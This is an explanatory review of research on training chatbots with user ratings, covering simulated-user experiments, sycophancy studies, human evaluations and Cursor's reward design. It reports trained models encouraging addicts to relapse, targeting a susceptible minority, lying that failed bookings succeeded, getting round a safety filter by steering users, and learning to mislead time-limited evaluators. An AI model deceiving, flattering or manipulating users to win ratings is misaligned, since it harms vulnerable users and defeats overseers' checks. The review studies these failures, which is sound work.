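Meta combined hearts with two other reward signals, and OpenAI introduced its thumbs signal alongside several other changes, so neither case shows what ratings do on their own. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on ratings from simulated users. The model learned to encourage users with addictions to relapse. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such advice, it learned to give it to them while treating everyone else well. Researchers have since reproduced parts of this result and found conditions in which the outcome differs.

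### Four settings and a scripted user

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. A second language model played the user. It read the conversation and a description of what the user liked, then rated the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10.

There were four settings:

- **Therapy.** A user with a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft talks to a therapy chatbot.
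- **Booking.** A user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool always fails, but the user cannot see this.
- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- **Politics.** A user asks a question that reveals their political views.

The simulated users were bad at giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, so the team converted their ratings into thumbs. In each round, the chatbot had 160 conversations on each subject. The ten with the highest ratings counted as thumbs-up, the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down, and the rest went unused. The team retrained the chatbot on these labels and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

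Unlike in sampled approval, every conversation here got a rating, so no reward model had to predict missing ones. Whatever the chatbot learned therefore came from the ratings, not from the kind of prediction error that may have affected Meta AI.

### Learning from single labels

The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. Although KTO learns from responses individually labeled good or bad, it matched or outperformed a leading method that learns from comparisons in their tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

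The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO applies this idea to probabilities. For each reply, it calculates how much more likely the reply has become since training began:

r = log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original model)

It then compares r with a baseline b, which estimates how far the model has moved from the original overall. Training tries to increase these values:

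value of a good reply = σ(β(r − b))

value of a bad reply = σ(β(b − r))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Suppose b is 1, β is 0.1, and a reply has become 20 times as likely, so r is about 3. The value is 0.55 if the reply has a good label and 0.45 if it has a bad one. Training can increase the first value by making the reply more likely, and the second by making it less likely.

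The baseline b is meant to prevent crude solutions. If the model makes good replies more likely through a change that also shifts everything else, b rises along with r and the value hardly improves, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the good replies. Developers can also weight good and bad labels differently, which helps when one kind is much rarer.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that when raters disagree about two replies to the same prompt, KTO with equal weights favours the reply that the majority prefers. This protects most users from the odd tastes of a few only when the prompts are the same. If prompts contain information about the user, a small minority of all users can be the majority among those whose prompts contain similar information.

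### What the chatbot learned

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, though it gave some bad replies in the advice setting and fairly often agreed with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

In the therapy setting, the chatbot stopped mentioning the consequences of users' habits and began to encourage those habits. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was thinking of selling medication from her workplace to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her on keeping track of the inventory. In the politics setting, it began to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme. In the advice setting, it left out the risks of a harmful step, and many more users took that step.

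In the booking setting, the chatbot often claimed that a failed booking had succeeded. At other times it asked for more details as though nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Users preferred these responses to hearing about an error. They could not tell that the booking had failed, so even a careful user would have rated the lie highly.

Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

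### When only 2% of users are susceptible

In these first runs, every user gave what Williams and colleagues call gameable feedback, meaning that harmful behaviour could win a high rating. This is plausible for a hidden booking error, which would fool anyone. It is much less plausible in therapy, where many people would be angry to be told to keep gambling. The team therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of susceptible users, who wanted encouragement, and users who wanted help to stop.

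The chatbot could see notes about each user. These described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

A model trained with 10% susceptible users could change its advice because of a single difference in a user's history. In one example, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small dose would get him through the week's shifts. With the rest of his history identical, the model tells him to take the drug if the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggests exercise or meditation if they describe him as open to other ways of managing stress.

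The arithmetic of expected ratings explains why a small minority is enough. Let q be the probability that a user is susceptible, given what the chatbot can see. Encouragement gains G rating points if the user is susceptible and loses L points if not. It pays on average when:

q × G > (1 − q) × L

If G and L are equal, encouragement raises the expected reward only when q is above one half. With no information about the user, q is only 2%, so encouragement lowers the expected reward. But if all susceptible users have a telltale note, and one in a thousand of the others has it too, about 95% of users with the note are susceptible, and encouraging them raises the expected reward substantially. The size of the susceptible minority therefore matters much less than how easily the chatbot can recognise it.

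The chatbot could also learn to target susceptible users from less obvious cues than gullibility. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of each kind of user, Williams and colleagues made susceptible users like red things and the others like blue things. The chatbot learned to harm the first group even faster than before, perhaps because a note about gullibility had initially made it more careful. Without notes about users, and with only subtle differences between their opening messages, it struggled to tell them apart after one message but could after two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

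Averages hide this sort of behaviour. If a chatbot harms every susceptible user and nobody else, the overall rate of harm is 2%, and a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Average ratings are even less help. They rise because the susceptible users are happier and the rest are no less happy, so an A/B test based on thumbs would show an improvement.

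### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix public safety-training examples into each round. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data.

The other was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The team tried several versions, including one with a long list of principles and one that used harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Users may never notice this steering, whereas they would eventually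 discover that a booking had failed.

The filter missed many of these subtler replies, although its instructions stated that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. It was better at removing harmful conversations in the therapy and politics settings, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully, apparently from the borderline conversations that remained.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The team used a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, one of them similar to the quiz questions xAI gave Grok 4.1. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users, and the differences vanished when 2% of users were susceptible. Mixing in safety data improved the chatbots' test scores but left most of the harm in place.

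The harmful behaviour sometimes spread beyond the training situations. A chatbot trained only to give advice, for example, also lied about bookings. The tests probably missed the harmful behaviour because they ask about other things. A model can pass a test of whether it resists a wrong answer about chemistry and still tell a lonely gambler what he wants to hear.

### How much depended on the set-up

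The experiment is good evidence of what training does with bad ratings, but poor evidence of how common they are, because the team wrote the simulated users' tastes into their instructions. A susceptible overspender, for example, "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The booking chatbot's instructions also included the words "if you don't mention the error, the user will not know", which comes close to suggesting the lie. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but argue that harm could still emerge if a small fraction of real users rated this way.

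That seems a fair defence for the therapy setting, given that some Claude users gave high ratings to conversations that had visibly misled them. But it doesn't show whether a company's other reward signals would prevent the harm. In the main runs, the only thing limiting the ratings' influence was KTO's tendency to keep the chatbot close to the original. Meta's chatbots were also trained on other signals, and they became only slightly less safe when Meta added hearts.

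How the examples were selected may have mattered too. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, point out that keeping only the best and worst conversations from a large pool gives rare behaviour a lot of influence. If three of 160 conversations involve susceptible users and all three get very high ratings, 2% of the users supply 30% of the positive examples. Volunteered ratings could have a similar effect if people with strong feelings are the most likely to press a button.

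Eshuijs and colleagues adapted three of the four settings and used a different training method, GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt. Under GRPO, a harmful reply can influence training only if the model is already fairly likely to write it, so earlier safety training offers more protection. Half the users were susceptible. The researchers trained 11 models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and measured how much more harmfully each treated susceptible users than the others.

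Selective harm still appeared, but the effect of model size depended on the setting. Larger models did less of it in therapy (rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84) but more in advice and politics (0.81 and 0.72). The therapy models received explicit notes about the user, while the others had to infer susceptibility from how the user wrote, which larger models may do better. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to these differences in cues and to whether the chatbot's role was therapist or general assistant.

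Larger models in the therapy setting also learned harmless ways to earn high ratings. Encouragingly, this means even users who want validation may reward a reply for its tone or its attention to their situation. But all 11 models are small and old by current standards, so the trends may not extend to the chatbots people use now.

Most safety tests run before training did not predict which models would become harmful. Sycophancy scores were an exception in the advice setting, where models that started out less sycophantic exploited users less. But larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so model size may again explain some of this result.

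### When the chatbot cannot tell who wants validation

Real users seldom say what they hope to hear. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when that information is hidden. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, in conversations with simulated users whose emotional reactions served as the reward. The share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from 0% to 50%.

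The team then tested the chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged. Each ten-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised it by about three points according to one AI judge and about four according to another.

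The chatbot had become more lenient with everybody, including posters who asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong. Leniency rose 11 points for them, compared with 13 for those who made no request.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot had become worse at recognising fault. They used a standard measure from psychology:

discrimination = z(share of blameless posters cleared) − z(share of at-fault posters cleared)

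The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The original model cleared 61% of blameless posters and 34% of those at fault, a difference in z, or discrimination, of about 0.7. With half the users seeking validation, the trends in the paper imply about 79% and 50%, or a discrimination of about 0.8. The chatbot distinguished the two groups at least as well as before, but its threshold for clearing posters was lower.

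When the team stated each user's goal during training, the chatbot's behavior was much closer to what Williams and colleagues had found. It cleared at least 96% of posters who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault, but was stricter than the original model with at-fault posters who had other goals.

Both results fit a chatbot that learns to maximize its ratings. If it can identify the users who want validation, it gets the best ratings by validating only them. If it can't, it has to balance their approval against other users' disapproval. In these conversations the disapproval had little influence, partly because the chatbot rarely challenged anyone, so training had few chances to reward it for doing so. Chatbots that remember past conversations may be closer to the first case, and those that don't may be closer to the second.

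Replacing the emotional reactions with ratings from another AI, which had no access to the users' goals, reduced the effect but did not remove it. The rater's input still included the users' responses, so pleased users probably influenced its scores. Standard sycophancy tests again showed little change. The study relies mainly on one small model and one family of simulators, but the team also examined six publicly released models with similar training. Five of them were more likely than the models they were built from to clear at-fault posters who asked for honesty. Those models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that validation-seeking users were the cause.

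Some users may also use their ratings to change what the model tells others. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small volume of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model repeat false information.

### Why training amplifies agreement

These experiments show that training on ratings can make a chatbot more agreeable. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when this happens. They consider a user who states a false belief and a chatbot that sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects her. Training raises the reward while keeping the chatbot close to its original behaviour.

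In the simplest case, all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies have another. The result is then:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × eᵏ⁽ᵃ ⁻ ᶜ⁾

Here a is the score for agreeing, c is the score for correcting, and k is the strength of training. Suppose a user falsely claims that salt feeds yeast, and the original chatbot agrees 30% of the time. If agreeing scores 0.5 more than correcting, training with k = 2 raises this rate to 54%, and k = 4 raises it to 76%. If correcting scores 0.5 more, training with k = 2 lowers it to 14%. Training thus shifts the chatbot toward whichever response the reward favors, and a larger k shifts it further. If the original chatbot never agrees with a false claim, training won't make it start, whatever the reward.

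Real replies vary in score, so under strong training, a few extremely high-scoring replies that agree with the user can make the model agree more often, even if replies that correct the user score better on average.

Whether a reward learned from comparisons favours agreement depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one, not on which kind wins more often. For example, in nine out of ten pairs of replies, 55% of raters might choose the agreeing reply, while in the tenth only 1% do, perhaps because it is dangerous. Agreement then wins nine times out of ten, but the average log-odds is about −0.28, so the reward favours correction. Mild flattery can therefore be popular without the reward favouring agreement overall, provided that raters punish the worst cases severely, which a thumbs-down doesn't let them do.

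Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of these questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the user. When the team picked the highest-scoring of many replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. Preference training therefore doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more sycophantic on every question, though it may often increase sycophancy overall. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 language models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it.

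The theory also suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with false beliefs. In the yeast example, a penalty of 0.5 would keep the rate of agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. But developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a chatbot might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, much as the booking chatbot got around its filter.

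Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that people may favour replies that agree with a mistaken prompt because they share the writer's mistaken belief. If so, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, as with thumbs. This bears on Schulman's question about whether one person should do both. A proper test would have users and strangers rate the same replies to prompts that contain a mistake.

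## Experiments with people: liking an answer and judging it correct

Experiments with simulated users can't show whether real people reward a pleasing answer over a correct one. Studies with real raters suggest that people often rate wrong or one-sided answers highly, but not always for the same reason.

Suppose ChatGPT wrongly blames the yeast for a baker's failed bread, and she presses thumbs-up. She may have thrown the packet away and be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. She may still have the packet, with the date on it, but not check. Or she may know that she gave the dough only ten minutes to rise, but like hearing that the yeast was to blame. The company receives the same thumbs-up in all three cases.

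Experiments can separate these failures to some extent. If raters have no access to the truth, their mistakes may only mean that they cannot tell which answer is correct. If they have the time and means to look up the correct answer, they are failing to check. To show that people knowingly prefer a pleasing answer, an experimenter has to make sure they know the truth before they rate.

### Advice about a quarrel

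Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a dispute from the Reddit forum that Zhang and colleagues also used. The forum's readers had judged this person to be in the wrong, but participants did not know that. They read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

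The table gives the effect of the endorsing reply compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
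| Likelihood of coming back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Feeling of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People gave higher marks to the reply that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement. We don't know whether anyone's real relationship suffered.

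The preference for endorsement was fairly mild. The margin of error suggests that the gap in quality ratings in the third experiment was about a third of a standard deviation. If ratings followed a bell curve, there would be about a 59% chance that a user of the endorsing chatbot gave a higher rating than a user of the critical one. But a reward model trained on many thousands of ratings could easily learn a difference of this size.

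Many participants probably didn't realise that the endorsing reply was one-sided, since they often called such replies "objective", "fair" or "honest". Others may have noticed and liked it anyway. The experiments can't separate these groups. Showing some participants the forum's verdict before they rated the reply would have helped. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People rated the supposed AI lower, but its endorsement affected their judgement just as much.

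There was also no neutral reply for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism more than liking for flattery. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to prefer the chatbot that took their side.

A similar uncertainty affects *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers concluded that people show both a "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI". These are different failures, because someone who is blind to flattery has not knowingly chosen it over the truth.

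### Wrong answers that look right

Questions with known answers make it easier to test whether raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. For the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. The model chose between two options and argued for its choice. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged programs, which they could run on their own tests. Readers had three minutes per answer and students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which.

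The team used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, the team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because the programmers tended to write a couple of simple tests themselves.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
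|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. For programs, approval and mistaken verdicts rose by almost exactly the same amount, so with accuracy flat, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. In one of the reading settings, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. (The study counted "not sure" as a rejection, which added to the errors when the model was right.)

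Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves. After training, its arguments were more consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for. One evaluator was certain that a wrong program was correct. The program had passed all four of the evaluator's tests but passed only 26.8% of the full set.

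The evaluators had a financial reason to be accurate, so a preference for pleasing answers is an unlikely explanation. They didn't become lazier either, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. The study therefore comes close to isolating people's inability to tell whether an answer is correct, but only under a time limit. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long and would take roughly 15 minutes to read, and people without a time limit had originally established the correct answers. With more time, evaluators might have caught many of the errors.

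In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how the models came to be so persuasive. They explain that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training saw a passage cut so short that 86–88% of questions were impossible to answer from it, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to be convincing instead.

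Chandna and colleagues retrained a newer model with full passages, using the Chatbot Arena reward. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original study had fallen from about 52% to 50%. They retested only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found that the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The original team told them that it had deliberately limited the reward models' information.

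This seriously weakens the claim that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. It doesn't change what the evaluators did, which was to accept about two-thirds of the wrong answers once the arguments were good enough. The flawed set-up may also resemble training on thumbs more closely than it resembles good paid annotation, since a reward model that predicts the baker's thumb has never seen her yeast. A chatbot usually does know something about bread, though, so it can also earn approval by being right. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback can create an incentive to mislead. (Carroll also worked on the experiments with simulated users.)

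People sometimes fail to check things that are easier to verify. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also missed contradictions and factual errors in the dense answers. This looks more like a failure to check than a lack of knowledge, because a reader can look up a reference, but the evaluators may not have known enough to catch some of the errors.

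### An adviser that is always wrong

The clearest evidence about people who cannot tell whether an answer is correct comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in some experiments but not in others.

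Participants who received feedback on the correct answers followed a consistently helpful adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two advisers were equally persuasive without feedback, and do not claim that people preferred the wrong one.

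Participants were told not to look anything up, so a failure to check cannot explain this. When they received feedback, most stopped following the adviser once they could see that it was wrong. Their trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. This also suggests that they did not knowingly prefer pleasant but wrong advice, at least on physics puzzles, where nobody's feelings are involved.

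The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, 90 students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. People would presumably notice a bad adviser sooner on subjects they knew. The main results are also about whether people followed advice, which a user can do without pressing thumbs-up. Still, flattering the participant was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

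The baker will get such feedback from her next loaf, but a user who asks whether her partner is treating her badly may never get feedback that clear.

Agreeable advice can also leave people's mistakes uncorrected. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices answered a quiz before and after working with one of two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Those who used the less sycophantic chatbot changed more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. A novice who kept a wrong belief would have had little reason to rate the chatbot badly.

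### What ordinary votes reward

The finding that preference data favour replies that agree with the user goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. They used public data from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful of two replies, described each pair by 23 features, and fitted a model to predict the choice. The model predicted correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, people favoured the reply that matched the user's beliefs.

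The user's beliefs are often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to assess whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. They then took the share of pairs in which the chosen reply agreed more than the other and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
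|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena's users | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak. In all three datasets, the chosen reply was most often exactly as agreeable as the alternative, and much of that preference involved claims that deserved agreement. Two other AI graders found the same overall direction. People in the Community Alignment data tended to disfavor replies that agreed with invalid moral claims.

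The Chatbot Arena result is worrying for companies that train on thumbs ratings. Of the three groups, its voters are the most like people who press thumbs buttons, because they are ordinary users judging replies to their own prompts. They favoured agreement most strongly on invalid claims about morals or relationships, and their preference for agreement was about twice as large when the stakes were high as when they were low. It is unclear from these votes whether people failed to spot the invalid claim or liked having it confirmed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions may also matter, since a Chatbot Arena voter picks a favourite while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values.

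Preferences may also contribute less to sycophancy than researchers have assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, the models' scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Much of the sycophancy in these models therefore came from the original training text and the examples they had learned to imitate. This is good evidence that preferences aren't the only cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't show what happens when a company rewards a model for thumbs-up ratings from its own users.

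### Warmer models make more mistakes

A chatbot can become less accurate even if raters reward only a pleasant tone. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer, which made them up to 30% less accurate than the originals and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

The Decoder, which covered an earlier version of the study, reported that the accuracy gap was largest when users expressed sadness, at 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 points when they expressed admiration. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and maths, so they apparently retained most of their knowledge but answered less reliably in personal conversations.

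The researchers trained for warmth directly rather than on people's ratings, but Meta AI also became warmer when Meta trained it on heart reactions. A company that rewards such reactions should measure accuracy in emotional conversations, because ordinary benchmarks may not show the decline and a sad user may be too grateful for a kind answer to notice it.

### When people mark flattery down

People sometimes react badly to flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 224 people used a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either moved towards their opinions or kept its own. Agreeing with people made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered their trust in it, but raised their trust in the neutral one.

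Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of something similar in their first experiment. Endorsement raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm and human-like than when it was neutral, a barely significant difference. Raters seem better at spotting compliments than unearned agreement. A company that trains on their ratings might therefore remove the gushing praise that people mocked in GPT-4o but keep the unearned agreement.

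The best evidence against a general taste for sycophancy is Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024). Participants used either a sycophantic model or the standard version, could verify the answers, and then chose whether to continue with the model. Those with the sycophantic model said they trusted it less, and they relied on it less. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' results, but their participants asked about disputes, where there was no answer to look up. People may welcome agreement unless they can see that it has produced an error.

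Knowing the subject probably helps too. Jones and colleagues found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only among participants who were already confident in their own answer. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programmers accepted a smaller share of wrong outputs than the readers, both before and after the model's training. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but the programmers had more time and could run the code.

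## Cursor: ratings from users who can test the output

Programmers can run code and see whether it works, so their approval should be better informed than the baker's. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains two of its models on users' reactions. Tab suggests the next change while the programmer types, and Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands on request. The figures about this training come from Cursor's own posts, which don't include the data outsiders would need to check them.

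### When Tab makes a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). If the model is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. Cursor therefore learns how users reacted to the suggestions it showed, whereas most chatbot replies get no rating. It doesn't need a reward model to fill in missing ratings, so this is not sampled approval.

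Unwanted suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess what the user will do next. Cursor therefore wanted training to teach the model when to show nothing. In the post's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

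Suppose the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a programmer has just added up some prices and there is a 60% chance that she would accept a line returning the total, showing it has an expected reward of 0.35. If she has opened an empty file and the model's best guess has a 10% chance of acceptance, showing it has an expected reward of −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The expected reward is highest when the model makes suggestions only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor could set a different threshold t by giving 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Its actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

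After each reaction, training makes the suggestion more or less likely in similar situations, in proportion to the reward. In the example, an acceptance has three times as much effect as a rejection, so the effects cancel out when users reject three suggestions for every one they accept. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because an updated version makes different suggestions. Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

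The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor doesn't give the original rate, but suppose users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions. If both changes are relative, they would now accept 38.4% of 79, or about 30 again, and reject about 49 instead of 70. Interrupting users less often is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

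Timing alone can substantially raise the acceptance rate. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that used signs such as typing speed to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion before the language model wrote it. Acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, although the filter did not use any code as input. Acceptance also depends on the person. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to be those shown to developers, and in projects, with higher past acceptance rates.

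An acceptance threshold also doesn't account for how much a suggestion is worth. With the simplified reward, Tab would withhold a fix for a serious bug if only 20% of users would accept it, but would show a closing bracket that nearly everyone would accept.

### What a programmer knows when she presses Tab

A programmer usually presses Tab to accept a suggestion before she has run the code. Unlike the baker, she knows what she was about to write and can see whether the suggestion matches. But she may still accept a suggestion that contains a subtle error or matches a mistake she was about to make.

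Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 programming students an assistant that occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that decreased a counter instead of increasing it. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions, by pressing Tab, also accepted a larger share of the wrong ones (rank correlation 0.73). This is partly expected, since someone who accepts nearly everything will accept the errors too. But these students could test their programs, and ran them 15.5 times on average.

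Accepting the wrong lines was only weakly related to doing worse on the task (−0.17), possibly because some students accepted suggestions quickly and relied on running the program to find mistakes. That can be a sensible way to work, but by the time a student finds the mistake, a company that trains on acceptances has already recorded the wrong line as a success.

Programmers often discard a completion soon after accepting it. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed completions that 1,141 developers had accepted. The developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. The dataset was built to study edits, so these shares may be lower among accepted completions in general. Cursor's 1.5 to 2 hours would be long enough to notice many such removals. However, its post describes a reward based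 on whether the user accepted the suggestion, and doesn't mention what happened to it later.

### Training Composer on what users do next

Composer's users have more evidence to judge by, because they can run the agent's code before they respond. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' responses into a reward. They don't list all the signals, but part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes. They judge the results by whether an edit persists in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor was already reporting similar measures for its agent in November 2025.

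Programmers often complain to coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, as classified by a language model. By comparison, BlenderBot 3's users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of replies. Programmers have a practical reason to complain, since they want the agent to fix the problem, and they can complain without pressing a separate button.

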